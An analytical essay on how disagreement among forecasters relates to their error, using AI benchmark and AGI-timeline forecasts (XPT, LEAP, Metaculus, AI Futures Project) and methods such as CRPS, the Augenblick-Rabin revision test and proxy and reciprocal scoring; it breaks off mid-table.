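Disagreement was a poor guide to total error on the four XPT questions about AI. The wider the spread between the groups' forecasts, the smaller the error. The groups were closest on the Olympiad, where they did worst, and furthest apart on QuALITY, where they did best.

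| Question | Gap between the groups | Ratio of their odds | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 6.3 points | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| MATH | 12.1 points | 2.7 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 17.8 points | 4.3 | 0.71 |
| QuALITY | 23.4 points | 3.1 | 0.48 |

Most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. When two groups both think an event is very unlikely, their probabilities can't be many points apart, and both score badly if it happens. The third column avoids this problem by comparing odds. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% is odds of about 42 to 1 against, while the experts' 8.6% is about 11 to 1 against, a ratio of 4. The pattern disappears under this measure. The groups disagreed about as much on MMLU as on the Olympiad and least on MATH, and neither fact would have helped anyone guess where the errors would be largest.

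Forecasts with a small spread near zero can also be excellent. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus forecasters for the chance of this happening before July 2025. The 73 people who answered had a median of 1% and a mean of 2.8%. It didn't happen, so each person's Brier score was the square of their forecast. Squaring a probability never makes it larger, so their average score was at most 0.028. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters gave a similarly low probability that looked equally safe in advance, but their Brier score was 0.95.

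Of the two climate questions, by contrast, the one with more disagreement had much more error. The groups' hydrogen forecasts differed by a factor of 1.3 and were wrong by factors of 1.7 and 2.1, while their carbon capture forecasts differed by a factor of 1.9 and were wrong by factors of 32 and 60. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because any two questions are likely to show either this relationship or its opposite by chance.

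A real test needs far more resolved questions. The correlation between spread and error among large US companies' earnings forecasts was 0.46. A researcher would need about 35 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that strong at the usual 5% significance level. For AI, only the four XPT questions above have both a settled outcome and a numerical spread, even counting spread between groups. The Metaculus tournament has many more outcomes, but Prieto's analysis covers only the combined forecasts, and Epoch AI's tables for the AI Digest survey give medians.

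Even the four questions are not independent. Progress in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together and contributed to the Olympiad result. If the questions were independent, a group with calibrated medians would have a 1 in 16 chance of underestimating progress on all four. If a single surprise determined all four outcomes, the chance would be 1 in 2. Epoch AI notes the same problem in its survey, where scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together and may reflect one underlying ability.

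LEAP could eventually supply better evidence, because it records individual forecasts on many subjects. The answers to its questions about drugs, electricity, ride-hailing and mathematics all depend on AI progress, but also on regulators, power grids, vehicle factories and a prize committee. To separate hard questions from bad forecasts, a researcher could compare the spread of forecasts on each question with the panel's error and with the error of a simple trend line.

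## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

No question about the arrival of advanced AI has resolved yet, so nobody can compare the spread of the forecast dates with the forecasters' actual error. Dates are also harder to score than benchmark results, because a benchmark always has a highest score at the end of the year, while advanced AI may never arrive and forecasters define it differently. Most forecasters also give only a median year, which leaves out how likely they think other years are.

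### What a median year leaves out

If an event never happens, the error in a forecast of its date can't be measured in years. In December 2024, the combined forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system assigned a 2.7% probability to it arriving after 2199 or never.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

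Those years apply only if AGI arrives this century. An expert who gave all of these answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%). The overall chance by 2065 would be 60%, so it would pass 50% around 2057, seven years after the median in the announcement. An expert who gave AGI a 45% chance this century would have no overall median before 2100.

A forecaster's median can also differ from the year they consider most likely. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an intelligence explosion that begins in 2027, when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on it. The team kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year. Other members had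 medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The most likely year often comes before the median because the event can't happen in the past but could happen many decades from now.

### Medians 15 years apart

Suppose forecaster A spreads probability evenly over the years from 2027 to 2037, and forecaster B spreads it evenly from 2037 to 2057. Their medians are 2032 and 2047, so the medians must miss by at least 7.5 years on average. But if we score the whole distributions with the CRPS, their disagreement only guarantees an average score of at least 2.5 years.

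Scoring the medians treats A as certain of 2032 and B as certain of 2047, which would put their probabilities that the event has already happened 100 percentage points apart for 15 years. In the actual forecasts, the gap is that wide only at the start of 2037, when A is sure that the event has happened and B is sure that it hasn't. The gap grows steadily over the ten years before and shrinks over the twenty years after. Disagreement between two forecasters contributes a quarter of the squared gap, summed over all dates. That comes to 3.75 years for the two certain forecasts and 2.5 years for the actual ones.

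The rest of the average score is the linear pool's own CRPS. For the two certain forecasts, the pool's CRPS is at least 3.75 years, which brings the guaranteed minimum average score to 7.5 years. For the actual forecasts, it is at least 2.5 years, which brings the guaranteed minimum to 5 years. The average score of A and B equals that minimum if the event happens at the start of 2037.

| Event happens in | Average miss of the medians | A's CRPS | B's CRPS | Average CRPS |
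|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 7.5 years | 0.8 | 11.7 | 6.25 |
| 2037 | 7.5 years | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 2047 | 7.5 years | 13.3 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 2060 | 20.5 years | 26.3 | 9.7 | 18.0 |

If the event never happens, the score depends on when we stop counting. The average CRPS is 58 years if we stop in 2100 and 158 years if we stop in 2200. Disagreement contributes 2.5 years in both cases.

### What the current forecasts are about

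LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. For its question, LEAP counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panelists agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the institute's announcement instead describes AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

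Metaculus asks about two milestones. The easier one is "weakly general" AI, which The Decoder described in July 2023 as a single system that can do several things a college graduate can easily do, such as solving the mathematics part of a US college admission test from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of a complex video game. The harder one has four conditions, including general robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and also too loose, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to do most remote jobs or contribute new scientific ideas.

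The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has arrived when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's latest forecasts. The forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

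In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Two weeks later he interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they mainly disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

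| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | Median November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a major slowdown |
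| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

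We can compute a minimum error only by comparing forecasts of the same event, and the table allows three such comparisons. The medians of LEAP's experts and superforecasters are three years apart, so if a majority of the panel agrees this century that AGI exists, the two medians will be wrong by an average of at least 1.5 years. The groups' full distributions hardly differ. If both were normal curves as wide as the typical expert's, setting them three years apart would add only about two weeks to their average CRPS.

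Forecasters at the AI Futures Project differ by up to 30 points on whether top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The one at 35% and the one at 65% will have an average Brier score of 0.2725 whether or not it does. If both had said 50%, their score would be 0.25, so their disagreement adds 0.0225. Kokotajlo and Erdil are at least 30 points apart, so their disagreement also adds at least 0.0225. Their average score will be at least 0.145, which they would get if Kokotajlo had said exactly 50%, Erdil had said 20%, and the explosion didn't happen. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge.

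Patel introduces the same interview with forecasts of two different events, so the gap between them can't be used to calculate a minimum error. He says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, in 2027, and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Treating these as forecasts of the same event would give a 13-year gap and a much larger minimum error of 6.5 years. In the interview, Kokotajlo called it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and superintelligence would come after that.

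We also can't subtract Patel's 2030 from LEAP's 2050, because their definitions differ. An AI better than every human expert would satisfy Patel's definition but not LEAP's if the company that had it didn't sell it, or if it cost fifty times as much as human workers. Even if the system were affordable and on the open market, most of LEAP's panelists would have to agree that it qualified. The institute has announced surveys only through 2028, so nobody knows who would be on the panel in 2050.

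*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they discuss how long is left, including the development of a particular capability, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. Forecasters may also choose an event for its practical importance. In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That probability is close to the lowest one from the AI Futures Project's forecasters, but this doesn't show that he and they agree.

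### Spread that comes from the wording

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people who had published AI research. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to perform every occupation. 80,000 Hours reports that the median answer for all tasks was a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations, it was a 20% chance by 2079.

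These dates are more than 40 years apart at similar probabilities. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping some jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines surpass them at everything. But the question was when automation would be feasible, and a preference for human priests doesn't make automating their work less feasible. Respondents also may not have thought carefully about the questions.

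The gap affects estimates of how much AI researchers disagree. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) quotes a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski that combines the answers about tasks and occupations. The median expert in the combined data gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts give 1% or less and another quarter give 60% or more.

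If all of these experts had forecast the same event, those figures would guarantee an average Brier score of at least 0.10. But suppose some of the 60% answers are about tasks and some of the 1% answers about occupations. If respondents understood these as different events, and machines could do every task by 2048 but not every occupation, both sets of answers would score well. The combined spread therefore gives a minimum error only if we assume the two events are the same. Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the distribution and the range of opinion rather than reducing the results to a single median year.

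LEAP asked its panelists to predict what share of them would describe AI progress at the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first misreported this share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panelists to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure.

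The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that respondents could have been answering:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked for the percentage, but titotal shows that a person with fixed beliefs could give a different answer to each question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress had been rapid and a 20% chance if it hadn't. The expert's probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

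The best answer for the percentage of panelists also depends on the scoring rule. If the same expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the best single answer is 36% under squared error, which LEAP uses, and 20% under absolute error. Three people who agree completely about AI and about the panel could therefore answer 20%, 23% and 36%. Because these answers differ, they can't all predict the vote correctly, but none of the difference comes from disagreement about AI.

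The wording can also hide disagreement. In another of titotal's examples, one person thinks there is an even chance of rapid progress and expects the panel to judge it correctly. Another expects the panelists to answer at random. Both say 50%, though they may have entirely different views of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the survey's researchers, said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. The institute defended the question itself, saying that the answers have to be scorable and that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Karger added that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's own view from that of their peers. Even if a forecaster will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful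 to know what they expect the other experts to say.

titotal accepted that some questions need to be scorable but recommended also asking directly for each expert's probability of rapid progress. That would show which part of the spread is about AI. The correction to the report can't show how respondents read the question at the time. Its description runs to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it.

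LEAP's later question about AGI avoids part of the problem because it asks for the probability and date of a majority vote, not a share of the votes. But someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take five years to recognise it should still give the same answer, 2045, as someone who expects AGI in 2045 and immediate recognition.

### When one person's answers conflict

People who answer different questions may all be right, but when one person gives incompatible answers to equivalent questions, at least one answer must be wrong. Differences in information can't explain the conflict, because the same person gave both answers.

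Suppose one respondent gave both AI Impacts medians, a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047 and a 20% chance that they can do every occupation by 2079. The chance for every occupation by 2047 is then at most 20%, because it can't be higher than the chance by 2079. If the two events are equivalent, this respondent has given the same event two probabilities at least 30 points apart. With answers of 50% and 20%, the average Brier score will be 0.145 if the event doesn't happen by 2047 and 0.445 if it does. Answering 35% both times would lower the score by 0.0225 in either case.

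This is the same reduction in error that Kokotajlo and Erdil would get by adopting their average, if Kokotajlo's probability were exactly 50%. But Kokotajlo and Erdil may each have a reason to think the other is wrong, whereas a person who knows that two questions are equivalent has no reason to answer them differently. Someone who bets on both answers can be certain to lose money. At these probabilities, they would think it fair to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if machines can do every task by 2047, and to sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if machines can do every occupation by then. If the events are equivalent, the payouts cancel and the bettor loses 30 cents.

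The AI Impacts survey assigned the two questions to different respondents at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs on average. The four-decade gap between their medians suggests that many respondents would have answered differently if they had received the other question, though it doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The answers should agree: a forecaster who names 2047 as the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening should also give a 50% chance when asked about 2047. But asking for probabilities at fixed dates tends to produce later forecasts. Both forms ask about the same event, so the gap can't come from respondents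 having different milestones in mind.

People can also change their forecasts by thinking longer, without new evidence. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster wrote that their views were between those of two members of the AI Futures Project, then corrected this after checking their own numbers and added that their views weren't very stable on reflection. Further thought may well have improved the forecast, but both answers were based on the same evidence, so at least one of them wasn't the best forecast that evidence allowed.

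### Revisions as disagreement with an earlier self

A forecaster who changes a predicted date disagrees with their earlier forecast, so the two forecasts must miss by at least half the gap between them on average. According to The Decoder, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was October 2042 in about mid-2022 and January 2026 in July 2023. These dates are almost 17 years apart, so the two forecasts must miss by more than eight years on average. January 2026 passed without weakly general AI, so the 2023 forecast was wrong, but its error will be much smaller than that of the 2022 forecast if weakly general AI arrives soon.

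The forecast for general AI moved even further. 80,000 Hours puts the 2020 median at about 50 years away, or around 2070. By the end of 2024, the median was January 2032.

| Date of the forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Not given |
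| July 2026 | Not given | November 2030 | Not given |

After its long fall, the median made smaller moves in both directions. New participants may account for some of these moves, since they can shift the median even if no individual changes their mind. The question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and 1,499 in February 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports nearly 2,000 responses alongside its figures for February 2026.

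LEAP follows the same people over time. Nine months after its first survey, it again asked panelists how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, partly because individual changes offset each other. Among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

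The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an easier milestone, an "automated coder", at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved that median earlier, to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The medians changed partly because measured progress on METR's time horizons was faster. But Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, also lowered the estimated time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one.

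In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again reported slightly earlier dates, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, all of the authors expected one in 2027. They say the largest single influence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

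These revisions mean that some of the forecasts must have been wrong, but not that anyone reasoned badly, since new evidence should change a forecast. When two people disagree, we may not know who had more information, but a forecaster who has forgotten nothing has at least as much when making the later forecast. If the forecaster is also rational, the earlier forecast's expected squared error exceeds the later one's by exactly the expected squared revision.

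### Augenblick and Rabin's test

In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test of whether people revise their probabilities too much or too little. The test compares the size of the revisions with the amount of uncertainty they remove, so it can begin before the outcome is known.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability *p* today and will give it probability *q* later. A rational forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction, so the average of all the values *q* might take is *p*. It follows that

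expected (*q* − *p*)² = expected *q*² − *p*².

Measure the forecaster's uncertainty by the stated variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Its expected fall is

*p*(1 − *p*) − expected *q*(1 − *q*) = expected *q*² − *p*².

The two expressions are equal, so a rational forecaster's expected squared revision equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, if someone at 50% is about to learn something that will move them to either 20% or 80%, the squared revision will be 0.09, and their uncertainty will fall from 0.25 to 0.16.

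The same holds for any number of revisions added together. Once the event has happened or become impossible, no uncertainty remains, so the squared revisions should add up on average to the uncertainty at the start. Two simple paths show how a forecaster can depart from this:

| Path | Sum of squared revisions | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 20%, 50%, 20% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

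On the path that swings between 20% and 50%, the forecaster makes large revisions but ends up no more certain. If many of a forecaster's paths looked like this, it would show that they were overreacting to news that meant little, or revising for no good reason. On the path that rises steadily to 100%, the forecaster becomes certain through small steps in one direction. If this happened often, it would suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly, because someone who noticed the pattern could predict the next step.

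For each revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). This is positive when the forecaster moves from *p* towards 50% and negative when they move away from it. Excess movement over many questions therefore means that the forecaster's earlier probabilities were too far from 50% on average. It doesn't show which probabilities were too extreme, or why.

A single forecaster's series of revisions is weak evidence of irrationality. A forecaster who swung between 20% and 50%, as in the table, will make a final move to 0% or 100%, so the squared revisions will total at least 0.40. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% should expect a total of 0.16. Because the total can't be negative, a rational forecaster's total can reach 0.40 at most 40% of the time, and that limit is far too high to rule out rationality.

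As a rough example, the Metaculus forecasts gave a 50% chance in December 2024 that general AI would arrive before January 2032. Drawing straight lines between the published percentiles gives about 55% in February 2025 and about 40% in February 2026, and by July 2026 the chance was above 50% again. The squared revisions add up to at least 0.035 and exceed the fall in uncertainty by at least that much. A total of 0.035 is only a seventh of the 0.25 that a rational forecaster starting at 50% should expect by the time the question resolves, and some of the movement may come from changes in who was forecasting.

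For dates, the test uses the mean and variance of the whole distribution. The expected squared revision of the mean equals the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster's standard deviation is 10 years now and is sure to be 8 years after the next survey, the variance will fall from 100 to 64, so the forecaster should expect the mean to move about six years earlier or later. It is inconsistent to expect the distribution to narrow by next year but the mean to stay where it is.

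Metaculus's median fell from about 2070 to 2032, and whether that was excessive depends on how wide the distribution was in 2020. If its standard deviation was 10 years, a rational forecaster would have had at most a 7% chance of ever moving the mean by 38 years. If it was 40 years, such a move would be unremarkable. The published medians aren't enough to tell whether the fall was excessive, because a small probability of very late dates can move the mean by decades and leave the median almost unchanged.

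New evidence should reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average, but it can sometimes increase it. The AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data would make the arrival date of an automated coder less uncertain. It answered that uncertainty should fall in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. If progress turned out slower than expected, the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

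Lifland and colleagues report that in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. They read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. If that is right, the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, about 24 times the total squared revision that a rational forecaster at 4% should expect. A calibrated forecaster should be this surprised at most once in 25 such forecasts. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues singled out this forecast because it had failed.

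Mowshowitz thinks that many people who moved their dates after METR's report were correcting for having updated too little before November, rather than updating too much afterwards, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. The AI Futures Project's three moves towards earlier dates in 2026 fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. To tell slow updating from a run of surprising news, a researcher would need the forecasters' full probability distributions at each date, on many questions that don't all depend on the speed of AI progress.

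## Using distance from the consensus to judge who is wrong

The guaranteed minimum error shows that some forecasters must be wrong, but not which ones. People who run forecasting tournaments want to know whom to trust before the outcomes are known, and one suggestion is to trust forecasters near the consensus and doubt the outliers. Several studies have tested versions of this idea, mostly on questions much more ordinary than the arrival of advanced AI.

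### Grading forecasts against the crowd

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a proxy, an estimate of the event's probability that is available immediately. If the proxy is 70%, a forecaster who said 60% gets a penalty of 0.01, the square of the 0.1 difference.

A proxy doesn't have to be accurate to rank forecasters correctly, but it does have to be unbiased. Suppose an event's true chance is *q*, and the proxy is too high by *b* on average and varies around its own average with variance *v*. A forecaster who says *p* then has an expected penalty of

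(*p* − *q* − *b*)² + *v*.

The variance adds the same amount to everyone's penalty, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If *b* is zero, the forecaster closest to *q* has the lowest expected penalty. For example, if the true chance is 70% and the proxy is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the average penalty is 0.01 for someone who says 70% and 0.02 for someone who says 60%. But if the proxy is always 60%, the person who says 60% has no penalty, while the person who correctly says 70% has a penalty of 0.01.

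For their proxy, Witkowski and colleagues used the "extremized mean", which pushes the average forecast *m* away from 50%:

proxy = *m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²).

Moving an average forecast further from 50%, for example from 70% to 84%, makes sense when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time, and two people each toss it once in private. If both see heads, each should forecast a 68% chance of heads on the next toss, but someone who knew both results should forecast 76%. If they had both watched the same toss, 68% would be right. AI forecasters share many of their sources, so they are probably closer to two people watching the same toss.

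Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on the Good Judgment Project's forecasts for geopolitical questions from 2013 and 2014. The data covered 426 forecasters and 98 questions, and 210 pairs of forecasters had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, the researchers used up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster, once with the proxy and once with real outcomes. They then checked each choice against the outcomes of 30 other questions.

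With 30 questions to judge by, the proxy picked the same forecaster as the check 65% of the time, and real outcomes did so 71% of the time. The check is unreliable because luck affects any 30 outcomes. If two sets of outcomes each identify the better forecaster with probability *c*, they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)². They agreed 71% of the time, which implies that *c* is 82%. Similar reasoning gives the proxy a 73% chance of identifying the better forecaster.

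With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, presumably because luck affects it less. With more questions, it did worse and seemed to level off at a lower rate. Witkowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the extremized mean was somewhat biased.

### Decisions that resemble other people's

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, studied yes-or-no decisions and measured how often each person agreed with the others. Suppose one person is right with probability *a*, a colleague is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

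*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

If a colleague is right 70% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with the colleague on 62% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, these figures become 44% and 48%, so the less accurate person agrees more often. Agreement is therefore a sign of accuracy only if the others are right more than half the time.

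Kurvers and colleagues found a strong link between agreement and accuracy in four sets of data:

| Decision | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to recall a woman after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Whether a skin lesion is a melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Whether a geopolitical event will happen | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
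| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out the better performers. In groups of three whose members decided alike, majority votes were also more accurate, because the members were individually more accurate. In simulations where people tended to follow an opinion leader, the link between agreement and accuracy weakened but mostly remained.

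The link appeared only in cases that the majority got right. In the others, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked", agreement didn't identify the people with the right answer. The XPT's question about an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was probably a wicked case. Both groups thought it very unlikely, so if participants had answered yes or no, nearly all would have said no, and anyone who said yes would have looked like a poor forecaster.

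### Paying forecasters to predict another group's median

The main argument for these methods is that some questions resolve too late to reward forecasters for accuracy. In 2017 Witkowski and colleagues gave the example of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Few forecasters would trust an organiser to still be there to pay them so many years later. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes a similar case for forecasts of human extinction and other catastrophes, and recommends also testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments.

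*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasters by their distance from a consensus. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same quantity, and each person's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median grows.

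In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and they expect it to lead them to the same answer as her, they have to do it too. This reasoning would still hold if the modelling led all three to the same wrong answer.

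Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned one group to compete for $100 prizes on the accuracy of their forecasts and another to compete on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery for the same prizes.

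On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group rewarded for real accuracy, −0.52 for the group rewarded for closeness to the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers scored all five percentiles people gave, the real-accuracy group had a small advantage, −0.61 against −0.51. On these short-term questions, rewarding people for matching a skilled panel therefore worked nearly as well as rewarding them for matching the outcome.

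In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used the method to predict US deaths from COVID-19 and the effects of 13 policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave only weak support to the policy the forecasters had ranked first, a three-week stay-at-home order.

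The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. For 2020, the combined median was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams agreed with each other, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed this shared error. A forecaster who expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would probably have lost prize money by saying so.

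### How these rewards change the spread

In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said their answers had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven gave as a reason that their own team's median, even if objectively inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's. Three thought they might have information the other team lacked.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to address that last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so the article is worth using. Large teams help with facts that other people can find, but not with a judgment that they don't share.

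In the paper's mathematical model, each forecaster has one private estimate with an independent error, and wants both to be right and to match the others. Reporting the private estimate serves both aims, because it is also the forecaster's best guess of what the others will say. The result changes if the forecasters also share public information.

Suppose everyone sees the same public estimate, and each person also has an equally precise private one. Both have an error variance of 1. The most accurate forecast is the average of the two, but the public estimate is a better guide to other people's forecasts, because they all use it. Let *w* be the share of the reward that depends on matching the others, and let *k* be the weight that everyone gives to their private estimate. A forecaster's best estimate of the truth gives the private estimate a weight of ½, while their best guess of the others'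 average gives it only *k*/2. The best forecast mixes the two, so

*k* = (1 − *w*)/2 + *wk*/2, which gives *k* = (1 − *w*)/(2 − *w*).

| Share of the reward for matching | Weight on the private estimate | Spread (variance) | Expected squared error of one forecaster | Expected squared error of a large group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
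| 90% | 9% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When half of the reward depends on matching, the spread falls by more than half, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error. But the typical forecaster's actual error rises, and the error of the consensus rises much more. Forecasters who care a lot about being right would resist this pull, and accuracy hardly suffered in the online experiment. But Karger and colleagues compared the groups' accuracy and effort, which doesn't show whether the forecasts moved closer together.

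### When the outlier is the most accurate

Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score. Four expect the recent trend to continue, and the fifth expects a much faster rise.

| Forecast | Distance from the median | Error if the score is 52% | Error if the score is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4 points | 4 points | 27 points |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 52% | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 54% | 2 | 2 | 21 |
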